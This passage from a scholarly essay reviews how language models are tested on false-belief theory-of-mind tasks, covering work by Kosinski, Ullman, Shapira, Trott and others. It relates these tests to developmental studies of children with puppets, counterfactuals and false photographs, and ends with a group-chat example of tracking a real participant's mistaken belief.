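Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used most of these devices to test eleven language models. He gave them 40 tasks, 20 about a moved object and 20 about a misleading label. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories for the tasks, because the classic ones were probably in the models' training data.

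In one task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes home wanting to play with it. In the three true-belief controls, John sees the move before he leaves, Mark calls and tells him about it, or Mark takes the cat out but puts it back in the basket. Swapping the containers in all four stories makes eight scenarios. The label tasks also have eight scenarios, with controls in which the person looks inside, hears from someone what the container holds, or reads a correct label.

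Kosinski used unfinished sentences rather than questions. He gave the model the story and the beginning of a sentence, such as "John will look for the cat in the", and scored the first word the model added. Another unfinished sentence tested whether the model knew where the cat really was. Each task had sixteen prompts, and a model solved the task only if it got all sixteen right. He reset the model after each prompt so it could not use its earlier answers.

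A model that chose between the two containers at random would have a (1/2)^16, or 1 in 65,536, chance of solving a given task. If it always gave the cat's location correctly and guessed only about John, it would need eight correct guesses, a 1 in 256 chance. Over 40 tasks, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of solving at least one. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 30. GPT-3.5 and the older davinci-003 solved eight each, the still older davinci-002 solved two, and the smallest models solved none.

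Guessing therefore can't explain GPT-4's score, but all-or-nothing scoring also makes models look further apart than they are. If errors were independent, a model that got 98 per cent of the prompts right would solve about 72 per cent of the tasks, and one that got 90 per cent right would solve about 19 per cent. These are close to the actual scores of GPT-4 (75 per cent) and GPT-3.5 (20 per cent). Errors probably cluster in the harder stories, so this is only a rough guide.

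The same arithmetic affects the paper's best-known result. In an early version without true-belief controls, davinci-003 solved 90 per cent of the tasks. It solved 60 per cent after reviewers had the stories revised, and 20 per cent after Kosinski added the controls. Some of the last drop would have happened even if the new prompts were no harder than the old ones, because a model that must get more prompts right together will solve fewer tasks. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the model had mostly been assuming that the character was wrong.

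Kosinski did not give the 40 tasks to people. He compared GPT-4's score with that of six-year-olds, using averages from 178 studies of children. He notes that his scoring was stricter than is usual with children, so the comparison probably understates GPT-4's relative performance, if anything.

He also repeated the prompts after each new sentence of a story, to see when the model's answer changed. In one label task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". After the opening sentence, which mentions only a bag full of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell a friend she had found popcorn. The prediction began to shift to chocolate when the story mentioned the label, and became certain once the story made clear that Sam had not looked inside. The answer therefore changed as the relevant information arrived, as one would hope. But the sentence about not looking inside gives the model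 much the same help as "Sally does not see this". GPT-4 solved 90 per cent of the label tasks but only 60 per cent of the moved-object tasks, and extra help of this kind may be part of the reason.

### Ullman's alterations and the stress tests

Tomer Ullman replied to the early version of Kosinski's paper within weeks, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He took two of the stories and changed a detail in each so that the character would no longer be misled. In one version, the bag of popcorn is still marked "chocolate" but is transparent, and in another, Sam cannot read. The model he tested, davinci-003, still answered as if Sam believed the label.

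Kosinski objected that a few chosen failures do not show how often a model fails. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) had meanwhile measured some failure rates in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended hints from people around him.) They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's original stories and tested several OpenAI models on them. The next table gives the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the stories about a moved object.

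| Version of the story | What the person should believe | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | The object is where she left it | 97.5% |
| Someone she trusts tells her about the move | The object is in the new place | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved it | The object is in the new place | 68.8% |
| The object is on top of the container, not in it | The object is where she can see it | 0% |
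| The containers are transparent | The object is where she can see it | 0% |

There were only 73 of these stories, so each percentage comes from a small sample, but sampling error does not explain a fall from 97.5 per cent to zero. An older model, davinci-002, did better than GPT-4 on the last three versions, scoring between 67 and 94 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues suggest some reasons why a newer model might do worse. People seldom write down what is obvious, so a model trained on their writing may be biased toward stories with surprising endings, and away from ones where a woman sees a cat and knows where it is. Developers also train newer models to be helpful, which may make the models treat every detail in a story as relevant. If the tester mentions a false label, such a model may answer that the label fooled somebody.

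Human readers make the same assumption, which is why the third message in the Sally story works as a hint. A story about a transparent bag with a wrong label is an odd one to tell. I expect some people would misread it too, though surely not all of them on every story.

### Familiar stories with new nouns

Writing new stories does not fully remove the risk that a model is repeating something from its training. Shapira and colleagues compared two of Kosinski's stories, one about a bottle of beer with a wine label and the other about a hard drive of audio files marked as video. The nouns differ, but the sentences serve the same purposes in the same order, so anyone who knew how the beer story ended could finish the one about the hard drive.

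To test GPT-4 on other stories in Kosinski's format, researchers rewrote 30 stories from ToMi as unfinished sentences. ToMi is an older collection of computer-generated stories about moved objects, some with details left out or repeated. GPT-4's accuracy was 87 per cent on Kosinski's original stories and 52 per cent on the ToMi ones, even without the questions about what one character thinks another believes.

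Kosinski has two answers to the objection that the model may have seen the scenarios before. First, a memorised ending would not fit the controls and the swapped versions, so the model would still need something like an understanding of beliefs to adapt it. Second, he thinks models may acquire this ability from stories about people with mistaken beliefs, much as children seem to. The second answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to check. As Shapira and colleagues say, nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4's training data to find out whether it learned from novels or from descriptions of the test itself.

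In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues tested eleven models on three kinds of false-belief story: the standard Sally and Anne story, a version with new names and objects, and an entirely new story that kept only the false belief. They also had 37 children aged seven and eight read the stories on a screen and type their answers. Most of the larger models did better than the children on average.

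The study by van Duijn and colleagues is one of the few in which children and machines took the same written test, but it partly tested writing. Naming the right place earned one point and explaining why earned up to two more, so a seven-year-old who knew where Sally would look could lose points by not typing much of an explanation. The format affected the machines too. GPT-3 did badly, though it had done well in Kosinski's study, and van Duijn and colleagues attribute this to their use of open questions, where Kosinski had used unfinished sentences.

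### What word statistics can explain

A model could also succeed without remembering any particular story. In ordinary writing, phrases like "while she was away" may tend to come before a mention of where something used to be. A model that learned enough patterns of this sort might give the right answer without keeping track of anyone's beliefs.

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages, made from 12 basic stories with 16 versions each. The versions differ in whether the character sees the object move, whether the last sentence refers to the character's belief or only to a search, and the order in which the two places appear. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) reprint one of the stories in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine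 to the fridge. David returns, and the passage stops at "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".

Instead of reading the model's answer, the researchers looked up the probabilities it gave to the two places and compared them:

log odds = log₂ (probability of the first place ÷ probability of the second place)

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the log odds are log₂ 4, which is 2. The log odds are positive when "garage" is more probable and negative when "fridge" is. They should be positive when David missed the move and negative when he saw it.

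Fourteen of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best of them, from the OLMo 2 family, got 74.5 per cent of the passages right. The average over all the models was 56.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

The researchers also had answers from 613 people, who each completed one passage. About 82.7 per cent of the answers were correct, which is better than any of the models but well short of perfect, even though the participants had passed the study's checks and a six-year-old usually manages the version with dolls. Some participants were no doubt careless, but 100 per cent is still the wrong figure to use as the human score on a written false-belief story. Someone who was right 82.7 per cent of the time would get eight items in a row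 right only about one time in five, so many adults might fail tasks scored by Kosinski's rule.

Trott and colleagues tested whether word statistics could account for people's answers by predicting those answers from each model's log odds, then adding whether the character had seen the move. If people were only following the patterns the model had learned, this added information should not have improved the prediction, but it did for all 41 models. The patterns these models learned therefore explain only part of how people answer.

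The sample left out the strongest commercial models, which might predict people's answers better. The term "word statistics" describes what a model learned from, but leaves open what it learned. A model trained only to predict words could in principle come to keep track of beliefs because doing so helps it predict the words. If a future model matched people's answers exactly, we could not tell by this method whether it kept track of beliefs or had only collected many patterns.

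### "Thinks" and "looks for"

Both the people and most of the models were more likely to name the first place when the last sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere than when it said that the character "looks for" it. The rest of the story was the same.

A possible explanation is that we tend to say "John thinks the book is in the box" when we doubt that it is there. If we were sure, we could say that he knows, or just that the book is in the box. The word "thinks" is then a small hint that John is wrong. Its effect on people was close to the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could be enough to explain this effect in people, but not the much larger effect of what the character saw.

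In the Sally story, asking "Where does Sally think the marble is?" rather than "Where will Sally look for her marble?" makes the false-belief version easier and the true-belief control harder. A careful tester would use both questions and report the results separately.

Rivière and colleagues show how much a score can depend on whether a passage includes the word "thinks". They tested copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different stages of training. The Pythia models, which were trained on far less text, stayed at chance whatever their size. The two larger OLMo 2 models improved, but only late. By the end of the first stage of training, they were above chance on false-belief passages with "thinks" and below chance on the same passages without it. Later training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer helped the largest model with the passages that lacked the word.

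They also asked about Marta, who moved the wine herself and so knows where it is. The largest model still favoured the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks". It also leaned towards the garage when David had missed the move, as if Marta shared his mistake. The model could identify where the wine was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it, but it tended to get wrong who had originally put it in the garage.

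This casts doubt on whether the model's correct answers about David show that it understood his belief. If it had worked out his belief from what he did and saw, it should have known that he had put the wine there. Rivière and colleagues think the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability.

### Newer models and wider tests

These open models are much weaker than the best commercial ones. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from late 2025, on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. The questions cover 46 kinds of task, and false belief is a small part of them. Models from 2023, such as Llama 2, answered about half of the questions correctly, while the two newest models answered more than 80 per cent correctly. Many of the questions on task types from earlier collections were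 so easy that nearly every model got them right.

Pairs of trained graduate students checked this test's questions, though no people took the test for comparison with the machines. The students in each pair chose the same answer on about 96 per cent of the false-belief items, whether these involved a moved object or unexpected contents. On stories about what one character believes about another's belief, they agreed only about 72 per cent of the time. The checks also showed that such stories are hard to write well. Eleven per cent of the moved-object items drew a complaint from at least one student, and a further reviewer found real defects in 7 per cent, which the team revised or threw out.

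GPT-5.1 had written most of the questions and provisional answers, so its score may be inflated. It still got only 62 per cent on a task about whether somebody who has or has not looked at something knows about it, which children master early, compared with 96 per cent on one about people who hide their emotions. All the models did badly on questions about what a scene looks like from another person's position. The median was around 20 per cent, while guessing among the four options would give 25. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks were originally visual and lost something in the conversion to text.

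Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead of stories because, they argue, a model may be able to finish a story correctly without simulating anyone's mental states. Models and people played repeated games against a computer opponent, in which a player does better by anticipating the opponent's next move. In a game about an employee who can work or shirk and an employer who can inspect or not, GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it did better than they did. The results weaken the case that newer models can only finish stories. But the games do not replace the false-belief task, because the opponent was an algorithm with no beliefs, true or false, and a player can do well by predicting its choices.

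### What a failure on an altered story means

Kosinski thinks critics conclude too much from models' failures on transparent-container stories. A model that fails one may not understand transparency, he says, and its failure need not mean that it cannot keep track of beliefs. He compares this to underprivileged children who failed an intelligence-test item because they did not know what a regatta was.

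GPT-4's scores on the altered stories lend him some support. The model usually changed its answer when someone told the character about the move, but never when she could see for herself. If it had answered as though every character were mistaken, it would have failed both versions. It seems to have taken account of what characters were told but not what they could see. Later models also scored low on questions about other people's viewpoints, which suggests that language models more generally have trouble working out what others can see.

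However, this defence has limits. If a model misjudges how a pile of blocks looks from the far side of a table, the description may be at fault, because such a view is hard to put into words. That excuse doesn't apply to a transparent box, which is easy to describe. Working out what Sally believes from what she could see is also a large part of the child's job in the original task, and the usual typed version makes this step easy by mentioning that she was away. A machine that can manage only with that kind of help has a real gap in its naive psychology, even if it handles beliefs well once it is told who knows what.

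The mistakes about Marta are stronger evidence against the OLMo 2 model because the passage states that she moved the wine, so eyesight is irrelevant. They still do not show that the model never tracks a belief, and they are weak evidence about larger models.

Shapira and colleagues go further and hold that a model that fails even one such task does not have theory of mind. That seems too strict, because about one in six adults in the 2026 comparison completed their passage wrongly, and nobody would say that those adults cannot ascribe beliefs. To judge a model's failures on the transparent-box stories fairly, we would want to know how often people make the same mistake on them.

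A tester in a live conversation can also look for the cause of a wrong answer. After the machine has said where Sally will look, the tester can ask whether she could see the marble when she came back in. If the machine answers no, although the box is transparent, it has misunderstood the scene. If it answers yes but still predicts that she will look in the empty basket, it has failed to connect what she sees with what she believes. The order of the questions matters because asking first what Sally can see would give the machine a hint, much like telling a reader that she did not see the marble move.

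## What changes when the third party exists only in words

In a typed test, Sally exists only in what the tester types about her. Watt suspected that this might change the kind of question the tester is asking, as well as how hard it is to answer.

### Watt's paragraph on invisible people

Watt wrote in one paragraph of his thesis that the puppets become "linguistic references to invisible others" and that questions about them "move subtly from being psychological to being hypothetical", though he left open whether this affects the results. He also published a revised version of the chapter containing that paragraph as *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*.

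Watt thought a puppet's form and appearance probably affect how readily people ascribe beliefs to it, much as people ascribe mental states more readily to some kinds of animal than to others. If so, a tester cannot simply translate the tasks into text. Watt considered looking for another test of naive psychology, perhaps one without false beliefs, or changing the medium to make it easier to refer to third parties. But he first wanted to find out whether any change was necessary, which led him to his argument from Jane Austen.

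Elsewhere in the thesis, Watt used typed false-belief tasks himself. He wrote a computer model in which a simulated judge gives a Turing test to a simulated woman and to a room that answers just as she does. The test uses randomly generated scenarios about dolls who come and go and a marble that someone can hide in a box. The more questions either one answers correctly, the more willing the judge becomes to ascribe mental states to it. Watt warned that the rules for generating these scenarios had no psychological significance, so the model doesn't answer his own question about invisible people.

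His contrast needs some unpacking, because a question can be both psychological and hypothetical. "Would Sally be upset if Anne lost her marble?" is an example. At least three things change when a description replaces a doll:

- Nobody can see the third party, so her appearance and movements give no clue to what she knows or wants.
- The narrator decides what she believes, and nothing she does later can prove an answer wrong.
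- A reader can treat the question as a conditional, "If someone had seen only this much, where would they look?", and answer it without treating anyone as having a mind.

Watt explicitly mentioned only appearance. The conditional is closest to the ordinary meaning of "hypothetical". It would also weaken the test the most, because the machine could then pass without using the ability the tester is looking for.

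### Puppets, pictures and people who have left the room

In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) compared how 362 groups of children answered questions about someone else's false belief. They sorted the third parties into five kinds: a puppet or doll, a character in a picture, a person on video, a real person in the room and a real person who is absent. The kind of third party made no significant difference to the answers, either overall or at particular ages. It also didn't matter whether the chocolate was real, a toy or a drawing.

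A single experiment with 12 to 20 children in each group could easily miss a difference, but the meta-analysis covered more than 4,000 children and did detect other effects. At 44 months, for instance, about half of the children's answers were right. Telling children of that age that someone had moved the object to trick the character raised the expected figure to 66 per cent. Wellman and colleagues would probably have noticed if replacing a person with a doll mattered as much. *Development of tonality and consonance categorization ability and preferences*, a study of children's musical judgements that itself used puppets, reports that Yu and Wellman's 2022 meta-analysis also found that children do about equally well with puppets and real people.

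None of the five kinds of third party in the meta-analysis exists only in text. The children did about as well with real people they could not see as with drawings of people who did not exist. Watt's invisible others are both unseen and unreal, and the meta-analysis has no category for others who are both. The combination could make the task harder, though that would be a little surprising, since neither part does so alone.

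Another comparison bears on whether the third party has to be real. Wellman and colleagues compared 117 groups of children asked about their own earlier mistake with 118 groups asked about another person's, in similar tasks. The difference was not significant, although the Italian study described earlier found the question about one's own belief easier. A child really held her own earlier belief a minute ago, and probably said it aloud. If children still answer no better about it, the unreality of a doll or a described person can hardly be what makes the task difficult.

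Watt may still have been right that appearance affects ascription. In an experiment with 144 German children aged three and a half to four and a half, the children attributed fewer mental properties to puppets than to other children or adults. But their performance on theory-of-mind tasks varied little whether the tasks involved puppets, children or adults. Watt's argument assumed that anything that changes how readily people ascribe beliefs will also change the results of a false-belief test, which apparently wasn't true for these children.

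Having nothing to look at could even help. Wellman and colleagues found that children did better when the object no longer existed by the time they were asked, for example because someone had eaten the chocolate. This raised the expected rate of correct answers at 44 months from 50 to 68 per cent. Perhaps children who can see the chocolate are tempted to point to it, a temptation that readers of a typed test don't face. However, unlike eaten chocolate, the marble in a typed story is still in the box, so a reader can still answer with its real location.

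### When the narrator decides what Sally believes

Suppose a woman leaves her glasses on her desk and goes out, and a colleague puts them in a drawer. Another colleague predicts that she will look on the desk. When she comes back, she goes straight to the drawer, because she had been watching through the glass door. The second colleague was wrong, and has learned something about what she knew.

Readers of a typed story cannot discover their mistakes in this way. If the tester adds, "Sally goes straight to the box," readers who expected her to look in the basket will usually suppose that the tester left something out, not that they misjudged Sally. The expected answer is correct only because competent readers agree on it, given what the tester has told them. In the comparison with language models described earlier, about one in six adults completed a written story in the unexpected way. No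 fact about the character could show whether they had been careless or had imagined that he peeped through the door.

Readers often agree because they fill in much of what the story leaves out. The developmental psychologist Hannes Rakoczy (2022) illustrates this with a dropped pen in *Puppet studies present clear and distinct windows into the child's mind*. If Sherlock Holmes stumbles and drops his pen, we assume it is on the floor, because we carry our ordinary beliefs over into the story. If an alien drops a pen on a planet where gravity works in reverse, we expect it to be somewhere in the sky. If we know nothing about the planet, we are not sure where the pen is.

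We assume that Sally remembers where she put her marble, still wants it and can't see through walls. According to Rakoczy, a right answer about a fictional case suggests both that the child has the relevant concept and that she has applied these assumptions to the story. A wrong answer could mean that the child lacks the concept, or equally that she thinks anything is possible in a world where dolls walk about. A tester can check a machine's assumptions by asking whether Sally remembers putting the marble in the basket. If the machine answers no, its wrong answer about where she will look may be reasonable.

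The narrator can also state the belief outright. In 44 of the groups in Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis, the experimenter either told the children something like "Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the drawer" or showed Maxi's belief in a picture. This helped, but the youngest children improved only from worse than chance to about chance. In some of these tasks, the experimenter then asked where Maxi thought the chocolate was, so a child could have answered correctly by repeating the statement. Young children evidently do not always accept the narrator's word about a belief that contradicts what they know. A program that copies phrases would answer correctly, so the question may be useless for testing a machine even though it is informative about a three-year-old.

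It made no difference to children whether the experimenter pointed out the character's absence or let them notice it. Mentioning Sally's absence in a typed story may therefore do little to help people, though it could still help a machine.

### Answering with a conditional

"Where will Maxi look for his chocolate?" has the same answer as "Where would the chocolate be if nobody had moved it?", which does not mention a mind. If readers answer the first question by answering the second, then Watt was right that the question about Maxi has become hypothetical.

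Riggs, Peterson and colleagues (1998), in *Are errors in false belief tasks symptomatic of a broader difficulty with counterfactuality?*, investigated whether children's mistakes in false-belief tasks reflect a broader difficulty with counterfactual reasoning, which is working out what would be the case if something had been different. In three experiments, they gave three- and four-year-olds false-belief tasks along with counterfactual questions about the physical state of things, which required similar reasoning. In both kinds of task, a child could make a "realist error" by answering with how things actually are. Children who made this error in one kind of task tended to make it in the other, even after the researchers accounted for age and understanding of spoken language.

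In a fourth experiment, children made significantly fewer realist errors when they had to work out a possible future state instead. The question "If mother moves the chocolate, where will it be?" is hypothetical, but it doesn't require a child to set aside anything she knows. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in reasoning against known facts, not in reasoning about an imaginary situation as such, though Watt's word "hypothetical" covers both.

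Two abilities can be correlated without being the same ability. In *Counterfactual conditionals and false belief*, Perner, Sprung and Steinkogler (2004) used stories about journeys to distinguish counterfactual reasoning from understanding false beliefs. In the simple stories, each starting point led to one destination. In the complex ones, a traveller could get from any starting point to any destination. Children between three and five were asked where the traveller would have ended up if things had gone differently, and what someone wrongly believed. Even at three and a half, children answered 75 per cent of the counterfactual questions about simple journeys correctly. They reached the same level on complex journeys about a year later, and on false-belief questions about either kind of story about a year and a half later.

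A child can often say what would have happened long before she can say what a mistaken person believes. One difference is that the experimenter who asks a counterfactual question tells the child what to suppose, while a child who hears about Maxi has to work that out from the events he missed. But the results do not show that this step, or any other specific to minds, accounts for the whole delay. Making the journeys more complicated delayed success by a year, while moving from complex journeys to false beliefs delayed it by only another six months. A false-belief question might just be a particularly complicated counterfactual.

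The philosophical article *Belief ascription and the Ramsey test* (2013) asks whether Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals could also explain how people ascribe beliefs. The theory grew out of the Ramsey test, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To judge "if A, then B" by this test, you add A to your beliefs, change the others only as much as you must, and see whether you now accept B. On Stalnaker's theory, "if A, then B" is true when B is true in the possible world that is most like ours among those where A is true.

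For the story about Sally, the procedure might go like this:

1. Start from everything that has happened in the story.
2. Undo whatever happened without Sally seeing it or hearing about it.
3. Work out where the marble would then be.
4. Say that Sally will look there.

If people do this, Watt's contrast is much weaker, because hypothetical reasoning would be how they answer the psychological question even when Sally is standing in front of them. The question is then whether somebody who follows the four steps has ascribed a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, philosophers usually expect a mindreader at least to ascribe attitudes such as belief and desire, ascribe their contents, and appreciate how they fit together. Someone who stops after step 3 has only worked out something about a marble. They meet these requirements if they also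 see that Sally will go to the basket because she wants the marble, and that she will go nowhere if she has lost interest in it.

The shortcut also fails for some false beliefs. Suppose that Sally comes back, notices that Anne's schoolbag is gone, and concludes that Anne has taken the marble home, when in fact it never left the basket. Undoing the events that Sally missed will not produce her mistake. The reader could still use the conditional "if Anne had taken the marble home", but to choose it, the reader must first work out what Sally would infer from the missing bag. It is then hard to say what more a psychological question would involve.

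The shortcut is also not enough to answer the question about Maxi's rival, because a child cannot work out where Maxi will send the rival just from knowing where the chocolate would be if nobody had moved it.

There is direct evidence that people sometimes pass the usual task without thinking about minds. Wellman (2003) describes an experiment in which Swettenham trained autistic children on a computer version of the Sally and Anne task. Most learned to solve it, and then also solved it with dolls. But they consistently failed other tasks that someone who understood false beliefs should have been able to solve. Swettenham suggested that they might have learned a rule such as looking in the container where the ball is not. These children could see the dolls, so seeing the third party does not guarantee that someone will answer by thinking about its mind. They could still do so when the third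 party is invisible.

### Outdated photographs and written stories

Deborah Zaitchik designed a control to test whether a false-belief task measures something other than an understanding of minds. In her false-photograph task, a child watches someone photograph an object in one place. Someone then moves the object, and the experimenter asks where it is in the picture. The photograph, like Sally's belief, is out of date, but it is not a mental state. The next table adapts this control, along with two of the conditionals, to the marble story.

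| Question | Answer | Must the reader set aside where the marble is now? | Is it about a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne has moved the marble. Where will Sally look for it? | basket | yes | yes |
| If Anne had not moved the marble, where would it be? | basket | yes | no |
| Sally photographed the marble before Anne moved it. Where is it in the photograph? | basket | yes | no |
| If Anne moves the marble to the box, where will it be? | box | no | no |

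Zaitchik found that preschool children had as much trouble with photographs as with beliefs, and her attempts to make the photograph question easier failed. This suggests that many three-year-olds fail the standard task for a reason that isn't specific to minds. However, in later experiments by Leekam and Perner and by Leslie and Thaiss, most autistic children could answer the photograph question but commonly failed the belief question. Their difficulty with Sally's belief was therefore not just a difficulty in setting aside what they knew to be true.

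The photograph is an imperfect control because it correctly shows where the marble was when Sally took it, while Sally is wrong about where the marble is now. A misleading sign is a closer match. If an arrow on the wall is supposed to show where the marble is, and Anne moves the marble without turning the arrow, the arrow is wrong about the present in much the same way as Sally. A tester could easily add a question about the arrow to a typed test.

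Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher (2003) made a similar comparison entirely in writing. They scanned the brains of adults reading short stories, some about people with false beliefs and others about photographs and similar things that no longer matched the facts. An area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded more strongly to the stories about beliefs. It did not respond in the same way to stories that only described people's appearance. Researchers now think that part of this region responds selectively when adults and older children consider other people's mental states, according to *Comparing fixed-array and functionally-defined channel of interest approaches*, a paper on methods for measuring infants' brain activity.

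This is the most direct human evidence on Watt's question, because the readers had only text about people who did not exist. If such questions had become merely hypothetical, we would expect the readers' brains to respond to Sally and to an outdated photograph in much the same way. However, nearby areas also respond when something unexpected draws a person's attention, so activity there is not a certain sign that someone is thinking about minds. A scan also cannot show that the readers needed to think about beliefs to answer correctly. Still, the evidence makes it unlikely that adults generally treat questions about invisible people as puzzles about marbles.

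### Sally was a doll

In the tasks that Watt compared with a typed test, the third party was a doll, though he implied that it was there for the child to think about. The doll had no beliefs about the marble, and even a three-year-old knows that dolls don't think. In *Theory of puppets?*, Packer and Moreno-Dulcey (2022) make this criticism of much of developmental psychology. They argue that researchers want to know how children understand other people, but frame the task as pretence by using puppets, toys and characters in stories. On this view, the question about Sally was already hypothetical when it was asked with dolls, so typing it changes very little.

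Rakoczy accepts that children are pretending but denies that this spoils the results. He imagines a psychologist who tests whether people can add by showing them pictures of carrots on a screen. This would still test real addition, because people apply the same number concepts to pictured carrots as to real ones and draw the same inferences, without mistaking the pictures for real carrots. In the same way, he argues, a child who reasons about a puppet's belief uses her ordinary concept of belief but keeps her conclusions separate from what she takes to be true of the world.

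He also puts stories in the same category as puppets, pictures, films and virtual reality, all of which require some make-believe. He thinks following a story is less delicate than playing with a puppet, because a child has to be in the right mood to join in a game and may be too shy. If he is right, using a description instead of a doll replaces one prop with another, perhaps more dependable one.

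In autism research, there was a more specific worry about dolls. Baron-Cohen and colleagues based their experiment on Leslie's theory that the same capacity underlies both pretend play and the understanding of beliefs. Autistic children tend to do little pretend play, so they might have failed the Sally and Anne task because they would not pretend that a doll had beliefs, even though they understood the beliefs of people. Leslie and Frith's version used human actors, which removed the need to pretend that the characters were alive. The results were still similar, so the dolls were evidently not the main problem.

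When an actor replaces the dolls, the child has a real person to think about, but the false belief is still as fictional as Sally's. An actor who follows a script normally knows where the object is going and only pretends to be mistaken when she comes back.

This suggests that Watt was wrong to separate puppets from characters described only in words, since the experimenter makes up the beliefs of both. The more important difference is between these characters and a real person who is mistaken, whose belief does not depend on the experimenter's story and whose next action could prove an answer wrong. A tester can bring such a person into a typed conversation without showing a face or a doll.

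Part of Watt's contrast still holds. The writer of a typed story still selects the relevant events for the reader, and, as Rakoczy says, pretence has its limits as a method. Children may understand what a triangle in a cartoon is trying to do without feeling sorry for it, and adults do not always gamble with imaginary money as they would with their own. A typed story may therefore be a good test of whether someone can work out what Sally believes, but a worse test of whether they would notice her distress or be moved to help her.

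### Whether the human findings carry over to machines

The evidence from people is fairly encouraging about invisible third parties, but the people in these studies already had naive psychology, or were acquiring it, before they heard about Sally. By the age of four, a child has spent years around people who act on mistaken beliefs, such as by looking for their keys in the wrong pocket. A doll or a story gives her another chance to use what she has learned from them.

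Rakoczy's defence of puppets depends on a known link between pretend and real cases. Pictured carrots are a good test of addition because we know that people also count real ones. If someone had only ever dealt with pictures of carrots, success with another picture would not by itself show that he could count real carrots. For a language model that has learned mainly from text, questions about characters in stories may be more familiar than questions about the person typing to it. The model might use the same method for both, but we cannot infer this from children who do equally well with dolls and people, because we don't know whether the two cases are linked in the machine as they are in children.

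The meta-analysis has the same problem. Wellman and colleagues showed that changing the third party from a doll to a person makes little difference to children, but it might matter to a program. A program that had memorised the story of Sally might do much worse with a mistaken electrician in an ordinary email about a fuse box. The brain scans are no better as evidence about programs, since they show how adult readers process a story, not what anyone must do to answer questions about it.

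A tester can still check whether a machine treats questions about beliefs as more than conditionals by asking it the matched questions about Sally, the photograph and the arrow, then changing one detail at a time. Suppose Anne calls out to Sally that the marble is now in the box. Sally will look in the box, but the marble in the photograph is still in the basket, and the arrow still points there. Suppose instead that Sally mishears "box" as "bag". She will look in the bag, although the marble has never been there and undoing Anne's actions would not put it there. A machine that answered "the basket" to all of these questions would be treating Sally like a photograph. A machine that changed its answer about Sally in each case, but kept its answers about the photograph and the arrow the same, would be keeping track of something that only Sally has, even though she exists only in the tester's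 messages.

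## Testing beliefs about people who are really in the conversation

In a typed false-belief task, Sally exists only as a description, but the person typing the questions has real beliefs, as does anyone else in the chat. If that person asks which platform the 9.40 to Leeds leaves from, and the 9.40 no longer runs, they have a false belief that no tester made up. The machine has to notice it to reply helpfully.

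Ordinary conversation constantly requires people to ascribe mental states to each other. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (Bonard, 2024) gives the example of Adrien, who asks Pauline whether Joe brought beer to a party. She answers that Joe forgot his wallet. Adrien concludes that there is no beer, although Pauline has not said so, because he assumes that she is trying to answer his question. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose theory Bonard follows, people communicate by recognising such intentions in one another. So when a machine talks with a person, there is always at least one real participant to whom it could ascribe mental states, even if nobody asks about them.

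### Reading a conversation and taking part in one

A tester can give the machine a finished dialogue and ask what one of the speakers believes. The speakers are then third parties, like Sally in the story. The tester can also put the machine into a conversation and check whether its messages fit what another participant believes. The conversation itself is then the test, so nobody needs to ask about beliefs.

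Early tests for machines rarely worked in the second way. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 tests of machine theory of mind. Only three made the machine an active agent that communicated with others and acted on its surroundings to complete a task.

A single message does not show whether it came from a live person called Owen or from a script with his name on it. The machine receives the same words in both cases and presumably processes them the same way. But a live person's reply depends on what the machine has just written, so the tester cannot fix it in advance. It also depends on what he believes, so it can show that the machine was wrong about him. The machine also has to track changes it causes, because anything it tells Owen may change his beliefs.

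### Owen and the van

In a constructed example, Nadia and Owen are going to collect a second-hand sofa on Saturday, and a machine is helping them plan the trip in a group chat. The chat shows people only the messages that arrive while they are connected.

1. They agree to meet at Nadia's flat at ten. Owen says that he has to take a phone call, and disconnects.
2. Nadia writes that the seller wants the sofa gone earlier, so she and the machine move the meeting to nine.
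3. Owen reconnects and asks whether he has time for an hour at the gym first. The gym opens at eight and is ten minutes from Nadia's flat.

Under the old plan he has plenty of time, but under the new one he would be late.

The machine has to notice, without prompting, that Owen missed the change and is probably still thinking of ten o'clock. A bare "no" would be correct, but the machine could work that out from the plan alone, so it would not be evidence that the machine had considered what Owen knows. A better reply would be "No, we moved it to nine while you were away." This tells Owen what he missed and leaves out the address, which he already knows.

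Owen's next message can confirm or refute the machine's assumption. He might write, "Oh, I still had ten in my head." Or he might write, "I know, Nadia texted me, but I thought the gym opened at seven." In the second case he did have a false belief, but it was about the gym, which the tester may never have considered. A plain "thanks" would reveal little, since people say it to be polite. A careful tester would therefore ask Owen in a separate window, before he reads the machine's reply, what time he thinks the meeting is.

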